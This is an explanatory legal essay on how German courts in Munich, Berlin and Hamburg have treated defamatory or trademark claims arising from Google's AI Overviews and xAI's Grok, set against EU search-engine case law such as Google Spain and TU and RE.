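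Who made a statement is unusually important in German law. A person whose reputation is harmed by a false statement can get a court order to stop it without proving fault, so the problems that defeated Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia do not arise. But the order must be made against whoever is responsible for the statement, and a search engine that only links to other people's pages has had much lighter duties than an author.

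### How two publishers came to look like a scam

The first plaintiff is a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). On 20 January 2026 the Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps, and included advice on what to do. Six days later the same search produced a similar text, with the added claim that the shop sent bills after telephone calls that never took place.

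Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the publishers. The court did not investigate how this happened, but there is a likely explanation. In a retrieval-based answer, the probability of the text depends on the question and on the documents D that the system has fetched:

P(answer | question, D)

A search for a shop's name and "scam" brings up pages about the shop and pages about scams, and the model writes one answer from both. The question already contained the accusation, which Google's software had suggested, so the answer was likely to begin with "Yes", confirming the accusation, and the rest of the text had to fit that.

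The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, which shows that the software could describe the two correctly.

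### What courts had required of search engines

The EU Court of Justice set the basic rule for people in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking his name to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The Court held that Google was a controller of the personal data in its results. A search for a name gives the user a "structured overview" of that person, which adds to the harm the original pages do. Google could therefore be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them online.

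In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies said that Google linked to articles containing false claims about them. The Court held that people who want such links removed must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, but do not need to win a case against the publisher first. If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must remove the link, but it does not have to investigate the facts itself. Where the inaccuracy is not obvious, the person has to go to a regulator or a court.

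Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German law on personality rights, which protect reputation, distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers". A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer only contributes to it, as a search engine does by linking to a defamatory page. An indirect interferer has to act only after someone has complained.

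Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these ideas to Google in two cases. In 2013, a company and its founder complained that autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to the founder's name. The court held that Google was in principle responsible for these suggestions because its own program had produced them, but that it had to act only once it learned of a possible violation. The 2018 case concerned ordinary links to pages that insulted a married couple. The court held that Google did not have to check pages in advance and had to act only when a specific complaint revealed a violation that was obvious at first glance. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that Google has no contact with the pages' authors and so cannot establish the facts.

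The 2013 ruling shows that a text can be Google's own without Google having to prevent every error in advance. Whose statement a text is and when Google's duty to act begins are separate questions, and the Munich court answered the first much more firmly than the second.

### Why the Munich court attributed the text to Google

The Munich court first noted that, unlike a results page of links and short extracts, the Overviews answered the question in new words, arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used, and gave advice. Its main reason for treating them as Google's own statements was that they made claims found on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of constantly changing their names. Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms, so the court held it responsible as a direct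 interferer.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's statement that it designs Overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. Most Overviews may do so, but that is no defence for one that does not reflect its sources.

Google had relied on two protections. The EU's Digital Services Act shields a hosting service from liability for material its users store until the service knows the material is illegal. The Federal Court's 2018 ruling gave search engines a comparable protection. The Munich court refused both because the text was not somebody else's content, and it explained why the reasons for protecting search engines do not apply to Overviews:

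- People need links to find anything on the internet, but they do not need Overviews. Google had not shown that liability would make AI impossible to use in search.
- Google cannot easily find out whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.
- If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of other false summaries would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites never made the claim.

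The court distinguished the autocomplete ruling, reasoning that a suggested search term is part of a question, while an Overview is an answer.

The argument about a gap in protection is the most persuasive, but it covers only claims that the software added. Some statements in the Overviews, such as the claim that the publishers ignored letters, may have come from customer reviews. The Munich court still attributed them to Google because no review contained them in those words. The publishers could have pursued the reviewers or the review sites over such claims, so for these statements the result depends entirely on Google's rewording.

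### Links, warnings and the duty to compare

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement remains liable even if readers could disprove it through research. German press law has likewise long protected people from misleading front pages, because many people read only the headline. An Overview also makes sense on its own, and these Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

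A prominent warning would therefore remove one of the court's reasons but not the main one. In the Walters case, by contrast, the warnings were central to OpenAI's win.

The court did not decide whether Google has to check the text before receiving a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice, but it said that one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint. It held that once Google has received a complaint, its duty is not limited to obvious violations. Google must then compare the text with its sources, which it had failed to do. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement the text is.

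The timing of a check matters because small error rates add up when a company checks everything. As a hypothetical example, if Google ran a checking program on every Overview before showing it, and the program wrongly rejected 2% of well-supported claims, an Overview with ten such claims would lose at least one of them about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After a complaint, an employee has to read one Overview and a handful of pages.

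Google also argued that the disputed texts had disappeared after a machine learning update. The court answered that nobody could rule out their return and that Google had not promised to pay a penalty if they reappeared. A German order of this kind applies to future conduct, so the publishers did not have to find a stored entry to correct. That would help people in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position.

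### Opinions that nobody holds

The Munich court asked whether evidence could show each statement to be true or false. If it could, the statement is one of fact, and a false statement of fact that damages a reputation is normally unlawful. A statement that mainly expresses a judgement is an opinion. When separating fact from judgement would distort the meaning, German courts treat the whole as an opinion if the judgement dominates. Opinions have more protection, but courts still weigh them against the harm and consider whether they rest on true facts.

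| Claim about the publishers | Type | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for dubious practices or scams | Opinion | Banned it, because it rested mainly on a false link to other firms |
| They have ties to those firms | Fact | Banned it, because a sworn statement denied any link and Google gave no substantial reply |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Banned it, because the reviews complained of poor service, not of subscriptions taken out unknowingly |
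| They send bills after telephone calls that never took place | Fact | Banned it, because the article behind it was about another company |
| They ignore letters and cannot be reached by telephone | Fact | Banned it, because Google had to show that it was true, and anonymous reviews were not enough |
| They work with a particular debt collector | Fact | Allowed it, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers did not disprove it |

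The publishers also failed to stop the claim that they sold subscriptions by dishonest means, because neither Overview contained it. At most, readers might draw that conclusion themselves.

US plaintiffs often have to prove that a statement is false, but under the German rule Google had to prove that its damaging factual claims were true. A company has little proof to offer when its program writes claims without checking them.

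The court accepted that the general accusation was an opinion, but gave it less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. Under this reasoning, a company weakens its claim to free speech when it stresses that its software only calculates probabilities. However, the court weighed only Google's interests against the publishers' and left out those of users, who may badly need a warning about a real scam when they search for "scam".

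### How far the Munich order reaches

The order prohibits eight claims about the first publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It isn't limited to Germany. It is an interim order, so the publishers only had to make their case credible, not prove it fully. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. No appeal ruling had become public by early December 2026, and the *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force.

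The GDPR did not apply because it protects living people and the plaintiffs were companies. The Munich court noted that the GDPR in principle takes precedence over national law. If that meant a person such as Anna Berg could rely only on the GDPR, Google might argue that she had to show manifest inaccuracy, as in *TU and RE*, while a company could invoke the broader duty to compare.

It would be strange for a bakery chain to have better protection than a baker. Two EU Court of Justice rulings help answer Google's argument. In *TU and RE*, the Court limited search engines' duty because they point to other people's pages, which is a weak reason when the search engine wrote the claim itself. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), it ruled that the GDPR does not itself give people a right to an order against future violations but allows national law to provide one. Neither ruling concerned AI, so a German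 court would still have to decide whether Anna Berg can use both the GDPR and national law.

### Perfume in Berlin

The Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), concerned "Duftzwillinge" ("scent twins"), cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. When users asked for imitations of a particular brand, Google's AI Overview and its AI Mode, a chat version of search, named sellers and linked to their websites. A company in a perfume group claimed that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly. On 1 June 2026 the court refused an interim order.

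Under EU trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it actively controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. The EU Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google did not use trademarks merely by letting advertisers buy them as search keywords. The Berlin court reasoned that Overviews were similar, because an average user recognises them as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It thought this would hold even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources.

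The court also held that Google did not decide what the answer contained, because the content depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the question. It found no sign that Google favoured its advertisers, and the advertisements above some Overviews made no difference. The competition claim failed because a search engine does not compete with a perfume company, and Google earned nothing from the links in the Overviews.

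The court's finding on control is hard to reconcile with its account of the technology. It described a model that generates a new text for each question from learned patterns and follows the system's instructions for summarising web pages. Google sets those instructions and decides how the search works. Google may not choose which imitation appears, and that is probably enough to defeat a trademark claim, but it controls much more than the phrase "technical conditions" suggests.

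The decision leaves open what Google must do after receiving a complaint about other people's infringements, because the perfume company had expressly said that it was not accusing Google of ignoring one.

### Campact and the Grok account

A German court had already held a company responsible for its chatbot's claims in September 2025. On 6 August, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with "a high share" from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. According to heise online, Campact did not even have tax-privileged status at the time.

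The order, LG Hamburg (2025), prohibits xAI from repeating the claim. The court thought users would give the post particular weight, rather than discount it because an AI wrote it, since Grok's own answers described its statements as based on facts. xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on an account it ran. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but it submitted nothing on the point.

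The order has limited value as a precedent because it is very short, the court held no hearing, and xAI did not defend the claim. The Hamburg court also did not examine whether Grok had recalled the information from its weights or searched for it. The post named a television news service and parliamentary reports as sources, but a model can cite sources it has not opened. The court considered it sufficient that the claim was false and appeared on xAI's account. Unlike a private chat, the post was also visible to anyone on X.

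### Whether the courts really disagree

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible. The summary in the Munich case went beyond its sources, while the one in Berlin largely matched the search results and included a link for each statement. The legal claims also differed, since a company can be responsible for a false statement without using a trademark in its own advertising. Both points are right and explain why each plaintiff got its result.

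The Munich and Berlin rulings still partly conflict. The Munich court also treated claims that may have come from customer reviews as Google's own, because the Overview had reworded them. The Berlin court would probably have called the same passage a summary of other people's content. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that search engines have always processed information automatically and that publisher-style liability would encourage companies to suppress too much. That concern is stronger when an Overview paraphrases its sources faithfully than when it invents a link to a fraudulent company.

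The courts also described users differently, but both descriptions can be accurate. Newspaper readers know that a court report summarises what other people said, and they still believe it. If the reporter confuses the defendant with a witness, the newspaper cannot defend the error by saying readers knew it was a summary. The Berlin finding that users do not think Google sells imitation perfume doesn't show that they doubt what an Overview tells them about a person.

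Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, but his list leaves out the Berlin decision. It includes two other rulings. The Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in September 2025 that a false Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed the case because, PPC Land reports, the summary was not false. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held a company responsible under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could bring the first guidance from Germany's highest civil court, although not on personality rights.

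### What changes when the system looks something up

When a system answers from documents it has fetched, the company can record which pages the system used, and the next search can pick up a publisher's correction without retraining.

But the model still writes the summary, so an error can arise in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

| What went wrong | Who can fix it | What Anna Berg should send |
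|---|---|---|
| A blog falsely reports that a court convicted her, and the summary repeats this accurately | The blogger can correct the page, and Google can remove the link or block the claim | Evidence that the report is false, such as an official certificate showing no convictions |
| Two accurate pages concern different women called Anna Berg, and the summary combines them | Google, since neither publisher made a mistake | Both pages, and proof of which woman she is |
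| No page mentions a conviction, but the summary answers "Yes" to a question about one | Google, since there is no source to correct | The summary and the pages it linked to |

Anna Berg's position is least certain when the blog is false and the summary repeats it accurately. Under the Munich court's reasoning about new wording, the summary could still be Google's own statement. The Berlin court's reasoning suggests that the older law would apply, so Google would have to act only after a complaint that made the violation obvious. She can avoid relying on either court's reasoning by sending the certificate to both Google and the blogger, which should also meet the standard in *TU and RE*.

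The comparison that the Munich court required largely establishes the two other errors, because Google can see from the pages that they describe two women, or that none of them mentions a conviction. She still has to keep a copy of the summary and its links, because the next search may produce a different text and cite different pages. With that copy she can show that Google's sources do not support the claim. Holmen could not do this with a ChatGPT answer that had no sources.
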